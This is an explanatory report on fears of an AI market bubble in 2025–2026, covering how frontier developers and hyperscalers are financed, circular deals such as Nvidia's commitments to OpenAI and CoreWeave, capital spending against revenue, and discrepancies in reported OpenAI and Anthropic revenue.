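# Fears of an AI bubble and what a market bust would mean for AI risk

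## What a bubble is and how AI development is paid for

Many investors and journalists call the rise in the prices of artificial intelligence companies in the mid-2020s an "AI bubble" because they suspect that those companies will never earn enough to justify it. The suspicion spread in 2025, when central banks and some AI executives began to voice it. It grew stronger in October 2026, when AI shares began to fall, and they were still falling on 4 December. Most commentary on the subject concerns savings, jobs and the wider economy, but people who worry about the dangers of AI itself ask whether a collapse in AI finance would reduce or increase those dangers.

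In this debate, AI risk means the risk of severe harm from advanced AI systems. That harm could come from misuse, loss of human control or accidents. Misuse includes criminals using a model to break into computer networks, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warns that the leading models are increasingly able to find and exploit flaws in software. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. Accidents happen when a system fails in a place where failure is dangerous, such as a hospital or a power grid.

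People disagree about how a bust would affect these risks. Some expect it to slow dangerous progress, while others expect progress to continue, perhaps in a form that is harder to control. Some think politicians would find a weakened industry easier to regulate. Others think governments would protect the industry, for instance with a backstop, which is a public promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private finance fails. Some also fear that safety work, meaning research, testing and policy work intended to prevent severe harm, would lose funding, and that the public would dismiss warnings about AI risk as part of the hype. All of these views depend on assumptions about how AI developers are funded and what happens when that funding falls.

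### Bubbles and busts

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings can justify. Even a useful technology can have one. Fortune (2026) listed the canal, railway and dot-com booms as earlier cases in its report on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Each boom began with a genuine breakthrough and drew in more capital than the returns could support. An opinion article in The National treats the price of AI companies and the importance of AI as separate questions, because the internet kept changing most industries after dot-com shares collapsed.

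Nobody can prove a bubble while it lasts, because the earnings lie in the future. In October 2025 the typical AI company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, traded at 31 times the profit expected over the next twelve months, compared with 19 times for the broader index, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a short staff analysis. A multiple that high could reflect either a bubble or profits that are about to grow quickly. *All chips in!* also cites work at the Bank of Italy that found the prices justifiable if the forecast growth occurs.

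In this report, a bust means a large and lasting fall in the prices of AI companies that also makes it harder for them to raise money. The definition includes both conditions because a fall in share prices, a shortage of funding and a stall in AI capabilities can each happen without the others, though people often confuse them.

In January 2025, progress in AI triggered a fall in share prices. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced a reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and shares in many of the companies that supply computing power dropped. Bank of England staff treat the episode as a natural experiment in what happens when an advance in algorithms casts doubt on the need for so much hardware. Companies can still raise money in some falling markets. Waters (2026), in *$6 Trillion Gone in Five Days*, a newsletter post written during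 the 2026 sell-off, reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, in a week when the S&P 500 lost 8.6%, and that investors had ordered roughly six times the stock on offer. A personal newsletter is weak evidence for the exact figures, and one famous company's success is little guide to the rest of the industry.

Funding can also tighten while share prices hold up, because shareholders gain whenever profits rise, whereas lenders get back at most the loan plus interest and so think mostly about the risk of failure. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers, which suggests that they considered AI companies an average risk. Shareholders, however, were paying prices that reflected expectations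 of outsized returns. The paper concluded that one of the two groups had probably misjudged the companies' prospects.

AI capabilities could stall for reasons unrelated to finance, such as a lack of electricity, chips or training data. A stall might well bring share prices down, and Bank of England staff list slow progress among the possible triggers of a fall. But if businesses were still finding profitable uses for existing systems, earnings could keep growing and share prices could hold.

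### Who pays whom

The AI industry gets money from customers, who buy its products, and from investors and lenders, who hope to profit later. Much of that money ends up with the companies that build data centres and design chips.

| Group | Examples | Where the money comes from | What it goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and lenders | Shareholders, banks, insurers, private credit funds | Savings, deposits, pension and insurance money | Shares, bonds and loans across the industry |
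| Frontier developers, which train the most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Users and business customers; investors or a parent company | Computing power, researchers |
| Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that own their data centres | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft | Established businesses, cloud customers, bonds, new shares | Data centres, chips, stakes in developers |
| Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity | CoreWeave | Rent from developers and other cloud customers; heavy borrowing | Chips, data centres and leases on them |
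| Chipmakers | Nvidia, Broadcom | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and developers | Chip design and manufacture; sometimes investment in customers |

The categories in the table are not fully separate. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so one company's accounts cover both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. Nvidia backs CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. This is an example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

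Everyone in the table also depends on a few companies. The Bank of England counts five large hyperscalers, adding Meta and Oracle to the three above. Their spending is income for the makers of chips and other hardware, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their products on the infrastructure the five build. If one of the five cut its spending, several other companies would therefore lose revenue, and the Bank expects a shock to lower earnings forecasts for many of these companies at once.

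Companies raise outside money in two basic ways, by selling equity or by taking on debt. Equity is a share of ownership, and the company does not have to repay the cash it receives for it. Debt is money that the company must repay with interest on agreed dates, even if the project fails. The most common form of debt for large companies is the bond, which Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, likens to an IOU that a business sells to investors. Hyperscalers use both equity and debt. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion from new shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of England, but regulators now worry more about debt.

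Whether a company needs outside money depends largely on its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their chips. If a company's operations bring in $100 billion a year and it spends $90 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $10 billion. If it spends $120 billion instead, it has to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow to cover the missing $20 billion. Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment out of their own operations, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain. In 2025, according to the Bank of England, AI-focused companies' investment needs outgrew what they could fund that way.

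Frontier developers tend to quote a more flattering number, the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A developer that takes in $2 billion in one month has a run rate of $24 billion, but it has not yet taken in $24 billion and won't if customers leave. The run rate is a fair guide to the present size of a fast-growing company, but it does not measure profit.

Hyperscalers keep some borrowing off their own books by using off-balance-sheet vehicles, which are separate companies that borrow to build or buy data centres. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A group of sponsors puts in equity, with the hyperscaler typically holding a minority stake. The vehicle borrows the rest from institutional investors, often private credit funds, which are non-bank funds that lend directly to companies. The hyperscaler then signs a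 long lease on the data centre or commits to buy its capacity, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders. Sometimes the hyperscaler also guarantees part of the deal. This replaces a large upfront bill with years of rent, which the hyperscaler owes even if demand for AI disappoints. The BIS box calls this "shadow borrowing". A Chinese-language news story, World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, reports the Bank of England's November 2026 estimate that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together total more than $4 trillion.

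By the rule of thumb that Aldasoro and colleagues use, the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the equipment inside it for three quarters. Yet most of the long-term debt so far has gone into buildings and facilities, according to the Bank of England. Chips have short and uncertain working lives, and most investors in company debt prefer to lend for longer than a chip may last. So the equipment, which is the largest cost and needs replacing soonest, is also the hardest part to finance with long-term loans.

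### From share prices to AI development

A fall in share prices doesn't directly reduce a company's cash. The company received its money when it first sold the shares, and later trades only move those shares between investors. If the fall does affect AI development, it does so in four steps, each of which takes time.

In the first step, capital becomes more expensive within days or weeks. A company that sells new shares at half the old price must give up twice as much ownership to raise the same cash. Lenders also charge more interest because a company that is worth less is a riskier borrower. Borrowed money in the stock market can deepen the initial drop. The Bank of England points to hedge funds, and to funds that use debt to magnify daily share movements and have to sell more as prices fall.

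Borrowing costs rose unevenly across the AI industry in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, published on 2 December, draws on an analysis of 110 bonds and their spreads, the extra interest that investors demand over a safe benchmark. Over three months, the median spread rose by 0.18 percentage points for the major cloud companies, 1.18 points for data-centre projects and 5.57 points for four CoreWeave bonds with no collateral, whose yields reached around 17.5%. The selloff therefore made borrowing slightly more expensive for Amazon but nearly shut out a neocloud that wanted to borrow without collateral. In the Bank of England's hypothetical crash, US shares lose 45% over six quarters and spreads on company debt in general widen by 3.5 points, much more than most AI borrowers had seen by December.

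The next effect, after a lag of months, is fewer new data centres. Companies can still spend money they have already raised, and most of the bonds that hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, which the BIS box describes as locking in funding for multi-year construction. Projects that still lack finance would be dropped first, though even then a borrower may find another way to raise money. CoreWeave said in November 2026 that it planned to avoid further borrowing without collateral at such yields through 2027, and Reuters reported that its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, would cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending.

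The effect on computing power comes a year or more later, because data centres take that long to build. Other delays lengthen the gap. Problems with power transmission, for example, have pushed the opening of Edged Compute's Chicago facility into 2028. Meanwhile, existing data centres keep running and half-built ones open, so "less computing power" here means less than there would otherwise have been, and the total could keep rising throughout a bust. Where electricity is the limit, cancelling a project that had no power supply does not reduce computing power.

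The last step, slower training and research, adds some months more because developers need time to plan and complete a large training run. Computing power matters here because models generally perform better with more of it, both in training and when working out an answer. Bank of England staff estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Progress also depends on the efficiency of algorithms, so researchers use the term effective compute for computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms become twice as efficient each year. Fivefold growth in computing power then gives tenfold growth in effective compute. If a bust cut hardware growth from fivefold to twofold, growth in effective compute would slow markedly but would still be fourfold a year.

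Together, these delays mean that the fall that began in October 2026 would hardly affect the supply of computing power before late 2027, or the abilities of new models until some time after that. These dates are rough, and the effects could come sooner for a developer that spends more than it earns, because it needs new money to pay for the computing power it already rents. If investors refuse, it may have to cut research within months, or move chips from experiments to paying customers, even while new data centres are still being built.

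## The circular deals of 2025

In 2025, some of the largest offers of money to AI developers came from the companies that sell them chips and cloud computing, and this circular financing added to investors' fears of a bubble.

Headlines gave each deal a single dollar figure, but the figures measured different things. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business daily, distinguishes cash investments from multi-year orders, conditional promises and estimates of what a stake is worth. In October 2025, for instance, Microsoft estimated that its stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion, but it did not transfer that sum at the time. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Adding the two figures would not show how much new money had reached the industry.

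Whether a promise is legally binding matters most in a bust. A company can drop a stated intention without breaking any contract, so the promised money can disappear quickly. If the company has signed a binding contract, it has to pay, renegotiate or default.

| Deal | Firm commitment | Conditional or only intended |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | None in the letter of intent | Up to $100 billion from Nvidia as OpenAI deploys 10 gigawatts |
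| Oracle and OpenAI, September 2025 | $300 billion of computing over five years | Oracle still has to provide the capacity |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrants on AMD shares | The size of the stake OpenAI ends up with |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave, September 2025 | Nvidia buys unsold capacity until April 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion | The amount depends on what CoreWeave sells to others |
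| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic buys $30 billion of Azure capacity | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia |

### Nvidia's offer to OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published near-identical announcements of a letter of intent, a document that states what two parties plan to do but usually doesn't bind them to do it. OpenAI would deploy data centres filled with Nvidia's chips and able to draw at least 10 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use, starting in the second half of 2026.

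Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that "there is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements", according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. The companies ended the year without a final deal. Nvidia's support took a different form in 2026. *Who’s paying whom?*, an October 2026 newspaper commentary by Liu and Mishra, lists a $30 billion investment through a private funding round, less than a third of the original ceiling, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

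The guarantee began as a much larger proposal. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion in financing for chips. By August, Nvidia had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The version it signed covers nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, which the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent on 20-year leases. Nvidia's exposure grows as each building opens, peaks at $105 billion and then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, according to Nvidia's disclosures reported in *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (ABC Color, 2026).

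Although the total guarantee fell by more than half, the amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July proposal to just under that in the signed agreement. Nvidia seems to have backed a smaller first stage on much the same terms. Per gigawatt, it could owe up to about two and a half times the $10 billion it once planned to invest, but it may never have to pay any of it.

Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028, and on 17 November 2026 it said it had made no payments under its guarantees. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, a personal newsletter that cites the contracts SB Energy filed with US regulators, writes that before a main payment, OpenAI would have to default and miss the deadlines for fixing the default, and Nvidia would then check the claim. Perera also points to a clause that lets the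 landlord sell a building but keep the right to Nvidia's payments, as long as the buyer agrees in writing. A later owner, or that owner's bank, could therefore hold a building with a failed tenant and no claim on Nvidia.

Nvidia also paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy on the day it agreed to the guarantees. It therefore supplies the campus's chips, has invested in both the landlord and the tenant, and guarantees the tenant's lease.

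### Oracle, AMD, CoreWeave and Anthropic

Oracle's agreement with OpenAI was a signed contract from the start. Global Finance reports that the companies agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and that two months later Oracle agreed to supply $300 billion of computing over five years. It gives the $300 billion figure for both deals, but they probably cover the same capacity, so the total is unlikely to be $600 billion. The contract averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026. Oracle's shares fell 30% in one quarter because investors doubted that Oracle could deliver the computing and that OpenAI could pay for it. It is unclear how much of the capacity Oracle had delivered by late 2026.

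OpenAI's contract with Oracle is circular only as part of a longer chain. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia.

In OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, the customer gets a stake in the supplier instead of the other way around. OpenAI agreed to use AMD's chips, and AMD granted it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case close to zero. If AMD's shares trade at $200, each warrant that OpenAI can use is worth almost $200. AMD is in effect giving a large customer a discount and paying for it with new shares, so the cost falls on existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. The discount shrinks when AMD's share price falls, which in a bust is likely to be when OpenAI most needs the help. In 2026, the German broadcaster DW still described OpenAI as having agreed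 to become one of AMD's biggest shareholders. It is uncertain how many of the shares OpenAI had acquired by the end of the year.

CoreWeave has the closest ties to Nvidia of the five. Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* that in September 2025 Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, a stake worth around $3 billion, and that CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for roughly $7.5 billion. Under the $6.3 billion deal, Nvidia must buy any capacity covered by the contract that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The contract works like insurance for CoreWeave against weak demand, and Nvidia would pay the most when its own sales were likely to be weak too.

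Kahn concludes that all the money Nvidia put into CoreWeave has in essence come back as revenue. The cash figures support that, but they don't show that CoreWeave bought the chips because of Nvidia's money. Most of the money for the chips must have come from elsewhere, and CoreWeave might have bought many of them without Nvidia's investment.

Nvidia later bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave shares, according to Liu and Mishra. CoreWeave's shares still fell in the 2026 sell-off. Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* reports that by 5 November they were down 70% from their May peak.

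The Anthropic deal combined a firm order with a conditional investment. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, twice the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest. Global Finance wrote a few months later that the two companies had "invested approximately $15 billion", reporting the maximum as if it had been paid. In October 2026 Liu and Mishra still described Nvidia's part as "up to" $10 billion. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 at least made it less reliant on its suppliers' money.

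### One gigawatt of the Nvidia plan

Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI never became the deal that the companies announced, but its round numbers make it the easiest one to follow. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, a note for the bank's investment clients, put the cost of all 10 gigawatts at about $500 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. UBS estimated that $35 billion of each $50 billion would go to Nvidia for its equipment, leaving $15 billion for land, buildings, power and other suppliers. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, a tenth of its total investment of $100 billion.

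| | One gigawatt | Ten gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Nvidia's sales | $35 billion | $350 billion |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Nvidia's sales minus its investment | $25 billion | $250 billion |
| Money that others must supply | $40 billion | $400 billion |

Nvidia receives $35 billion for its chips and pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares, which leaves it with $25 billion before the cost of making the chips. If the shares keep their value, Nvidia has sold the chips at full price, but if they become worthless, it has in effect sold them for $25 billion, a discount of 29%.

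The other $40 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers, its other shareholders, lenders, or a partner that builds the data centre and rents it out. If a gigawatt costs $60 billion, the upper end of UBS's range, they must provide $50 billion. The project therefore can't go ahead unless parties other than Nvidia agree to pay for most of it.

Nvidia's share makes the rest easier to raise. Kahn reported that start-ups had often paid up to 15% to borrow for data centres, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's backing had brought OpenAI and CoreWeave closer to the lower rates. One analyst he quoted compared this backing to parents co-signing a mortgage. If OpenAI and its partners borrowed the whole $40 billion, paying 8% instead of 15% would save them $2.8 billion a year in interest. The jump in CoreWeave's bond yields in late 2026 suggests that this advantage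 can disappear when lenders become nervous, at least for loans without collateral.

The timing of Nvidia's investment also limits how much it could help in a bust. Nvidia planned to invest as each gigawatt came into use, so someone else would have had to finance much of the construction first. UBS sees the staged investment as an advantage, because Nvidia would stop investing if OpenAI's business disappointed. But OpenAI would then lose Nvidia's support at about the same time as that of its other investors.

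### Why circular deals can mislead

Investors often treat a chipmaker's sales as evidence of demand for its chips. If a customer receives $10 billion from Nvidia and then buys $35 billion of Nvidia's equipment, the sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than if the customer had raised all the money elsewhere.

Share prices can magnify the error. Suppose that $5 billion of the recycled $10 billion is profit, and that investors pay 31 times profits, the multiple at which the typical AI company traded in October 2025. If they assume the profit will recur every year, they add $155 billion to Nvidia's value because of $10 billion that came from Nvidia itself. A careful investor would discount those sales, but they can be hard to identify. Kahn notes that Nvidia considers many of its deals too small to report individually, and that money often passes through a third company before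 it returns. In one arrangement, the neocloud Lambda bought Nvidia chips with loans secured by the chips, then rented thousands of them back to Nvidia. Lambda's lenders were therefore relying partly on Nvidia's rent.

Financing a customer also exposes the supplier to that customer twice. If OpenAI's growth disappoints, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI lose value and OpenAI orders fewer chips. In the one-gigawatt example, if OpenAI cancelled the next gigawatt, Nvidia would lose $35 billion in sales and might also have to write off the $10 billion it had invested in the last one. A guarantee adds to the loss if OpenAI stops paying its rent.

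These exposures grew quickly in 2026. Nvidia spent $58 billion on shares in other companies in the first nine months of its fiscal year, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. Not all of those companies are Nvidia's customers. But the Bank of England wrote in November 2026 that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. The article also mentions fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" underpinning the industry.

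### The case for financing customers

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, often for good reasons. A chipmaker can see how fast a customer is using its chips, so it may judge the customer's prospects better than a bank could. Outside lenders would have to pay for the same information, and some would refuse to lend at all. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* cites a BIS study that gives this as one of the main explanations. Customers also have reasons to invest in suppliers, such as securing a scarce component.

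Memory chips are scarce. UBS noted that OpenAI had agreed to buy memory chips equal to half of the world's current capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, and ABC Color reports that the company attributed the increase mainly to multi-year purchases of memory. A long-term order backed by a supplier's money can persuade manufacturers to expand when a shortage is holding up construction.

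But a shortage of chips does not prove that AI users will pay enough to cover the cost. Developers may order more than they need because they fear missing out, and their suppliers' money lets them do so. If the orders later shrink, Nvidia will still be committed to buying the memory.

UBS also argued that the deals were small relative to Nvidia's business. It calculated that one gigawatt of sales to OpenAI would equal up to 13% of the revenue that analysts expected Nvidia to earn in 2026. Kahn reported an estimate from New Street Research, an investment research firm, that put the same $35 billion at about 27% of Nvidia's revenue in its previous fiscal year. Both percentages are right, but UBS used the revenue that Nvidia would have after another year of the boom, so its reassurance depended partly on the boom continuing. The note also recommended investing in AI shares, which gave the bank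 an interest in reaching this conclusion.

### How much AI companies invest in one another

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Zhang, 2026), a BIS study, tried to measure the pattern across the industry. It found that 55.2% of the investment AI companies received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Of the money AI companies put into investment deals, 28.7% went to other AI companies. The percentages differ because the first is a share of all the investment AI companies received, while the second is a share of all the investment they made, including in other industries.

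Neither number is the share of money that was circular, because one AI company can invest in another without doing business with it. Zhang counted a relationship as circular only if one of the two companies also supplied the other at some point in those years. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*, a French summary of the study, reports that such deals made up 16.1% of transactions between AI companies but 46.4% of their value. In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor sold to the company it invested in, as Nvidia does with CoreWeave.

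Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies came through deals of this kind. The true share is probably lower, because Zhang's method counted all of a $10 billion funding round even if a supplier contributed only $1 billion, and because the deals included mergers and joint ventures as well as share purchases.

The study also provides evidence about the claim that such arrangements are common. In a large sample of US companies, only 3.3% of customer-supplier relationships included an ownership stake, while 15.2% of those in computing and AI infrastructure included some form of financing. Suppliers in other industries often let customers pay later, which the 3.3% figure doesn't count, but they rarely buy a stake in the customer.

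### The telecom loans of the late 1990s

Critics of the AI deals most often compare them with the loans that telecom equipment makers gave their customers during the dot-com boom. Cisco, Lucent and Nortel lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By Kahn's account, just before the crash Cisco and Nortel had extended financing worth more than 10% of their annual revenue, and total financing from the top five makers exceeded 123% of their combined earnings. The borrowers installed far more cable and switching equipment than anyone needed. When many of them failed, the makers lost future orders and were left with unpaid loans. Network equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade.

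Some companies went further, including Global Crossing, which ran fibre-optic networks. It paid other companies for services while they agreed to buy exactly the same value from it, often at the end of a quarter so that it could meet its sales forecasts. The AI deals have a clearer purpose, because they pay for chips and data centres that developers use. The companies also announce the largest deals. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor quoted by Global Finance, argues that investors who buy Microsoft shares know they are also buying a little of OpenAI.

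The difference in scale was reassuring at first, because one gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's planned investment equalled less than 4% of its expected 2026 revenue, well below the share of revenue that Cisco and Nortel had lent. By late 2026 the comparison was less reassuring, because Nvidia had spent much more on shares and added $118 billion in various guarantees, including the one in Ohio. The guarantees resemble the telecom loans more closely than the original plan did, since Nvidia would lose money if a customer could not pay its debts.

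Nvidia was also far more profitable than many of the telecom companies. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, told Global Finance he was sure it would survive, though he expected its share price to fall severely if its orders collapsed. Weaker companies in the chain might not survive, and *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models how their failure could spread. In the model, companies race for a few dominant positions and invest about 50% more than would be efficient. Borrowing and circular stakes let them commit money earlier, which makes a bust more likely. A company that fails then has to sell specialised hardware cheaply, and its losses pass to the companies that own part of it or lent to it. A single failure can bring down others, especially where a few large companies hold most of the stakes, though this result depends on the assumption that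 only a few companies can win.

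## Spending against revenue, and who called it a bubble

Circular deals make chip sales an unreliable sign of demand, so investors also compare the industry's spending with what its users pay. Spending far exceeded revenue every year from 2024 to 2026, although revenue grew faster.

### Capital spending at the largest companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on AI data centres. Their combined capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In January 2026 they planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog post that compiles company results. By late April their plans totalled as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). By July the upper figure was $745 billion.

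In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion. Microsoft had cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut did not signal weaker demand. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will probably reach $1 trillion.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
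| Capital spending by the four companies | About $250 billion | More than $400 billion | $720–740 billion planned |
| OpenAI's run rate | About $6 billion | Over $20 billion | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| Anthropic's booked revenue | $0.4 billion | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |

The spending totals include some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out some AI projects. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will mostly pay for using them through rent.

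In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' cash from operations exceeded their capital spending by $144 billion. A year later that surplus had almost vanished, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment website. Cash from operations had risen by 24% to $498 billion, but capital spending had risen by 93% to $497 billion. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

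Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of capital spending over the same nine months, probably because he includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. By his figures, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory for chip sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic together booked about $27 billion of revenue in that quarter, equal to about 13% of the four companies' capital spending. For all of 2025, the figure was roughly 4%. Data centres last for years and also serve many other customers, so the two developers' revenue doesn't have to cover all of that spending in the same period. But the developers also have to pay for staff, research and electricity before any of their revenue can repay investors.

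### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May 2026 and more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026). The $100 billion in the headline was a projection for the end of the year. Anthropic later disclosed a run rate of about $71 billion for the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

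Anthropic also had to publish its accounts because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and these are better evidence than a run rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue was $16.96 billion. This was 47% more than in the second quarter, but growth had slowed, since revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

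Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, mostly because of accounting rules. Anthropic had raised money through instruments that investors could convert into shares, and as the company's valuation rose, it had to record the increase in their value as a loss. The operating figures are therefore a better guide to whether the business covers its costs. They show a company close to breaking even while growing very fast, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasised the return to a loss.

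### Why reports of OpenAI's revenue differ by $20 billion

OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders know its revenue mostly from leaks. In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was approaching $70 billion. Reuters's own source gave the same figure and said the rate had risen more than 70% since July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. On 8 October, the Financial Times, citing documents shared with investors, reported that the figure was close to $50 billion.

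Most of the gap comes from how developers count sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a developer's model and Amazon keeps $16, the developer can report $100 or $84. Anthropic reports the full amount, but OpenAI counts such sales differently.

Investors who wanted to compare the two companies adjusted OpenAI's figure up to $40 billion in August, according to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the Financial Times story. OpenAI then told investors that revenue had grown by more than 70%. Growth of 70% on the adjusted $40 billion gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC had originally reported, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) notes.

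It is less clear who was responsible for the higher figure. Exame's account suggests that investors produced it by combining two numbers. But Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had told investors at an earlier event that its run rate was approaching $70 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

OpenAI's quarterly revenue fits the lower figure. The Wall Street Journal reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. A run rate that grew by 70% during the quarter to about $50 billion would have started near $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, producing about $10 billion of revenue. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion would have produced nearly $14 billion.

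The newspaper's later report that OpenAI had a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November therefore means that revenue stopped growing, not that it fell by $20 billion in two months. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), Hindustan Times' republication of the article, put the figure nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, so the outlook must have been about $62 billion. In October OpenAI had told investors that it expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Inc. Russia (2026). Reaching that from $50 billion would require 40% growth in December alone.

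Anonymous sources familiar with the matter blamed the slowdown largely on a weak reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said publicly that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, so at least that starting figure is fairly reliable. Price cuts may also have contributed, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have lowered the prices of some models, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

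OpenAI's trouble is weak evidence that demand for AI as a whole has stalled, because Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October. Some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic. The difference between the two companies' accounting does not explain Anthropic's lead. Business Standard reports that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of the revenue from sales made through them, and that those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If those proportions still hold, subtracting the partners' share would lower Anthropic's September run rate by 8%, to about $65 billion.

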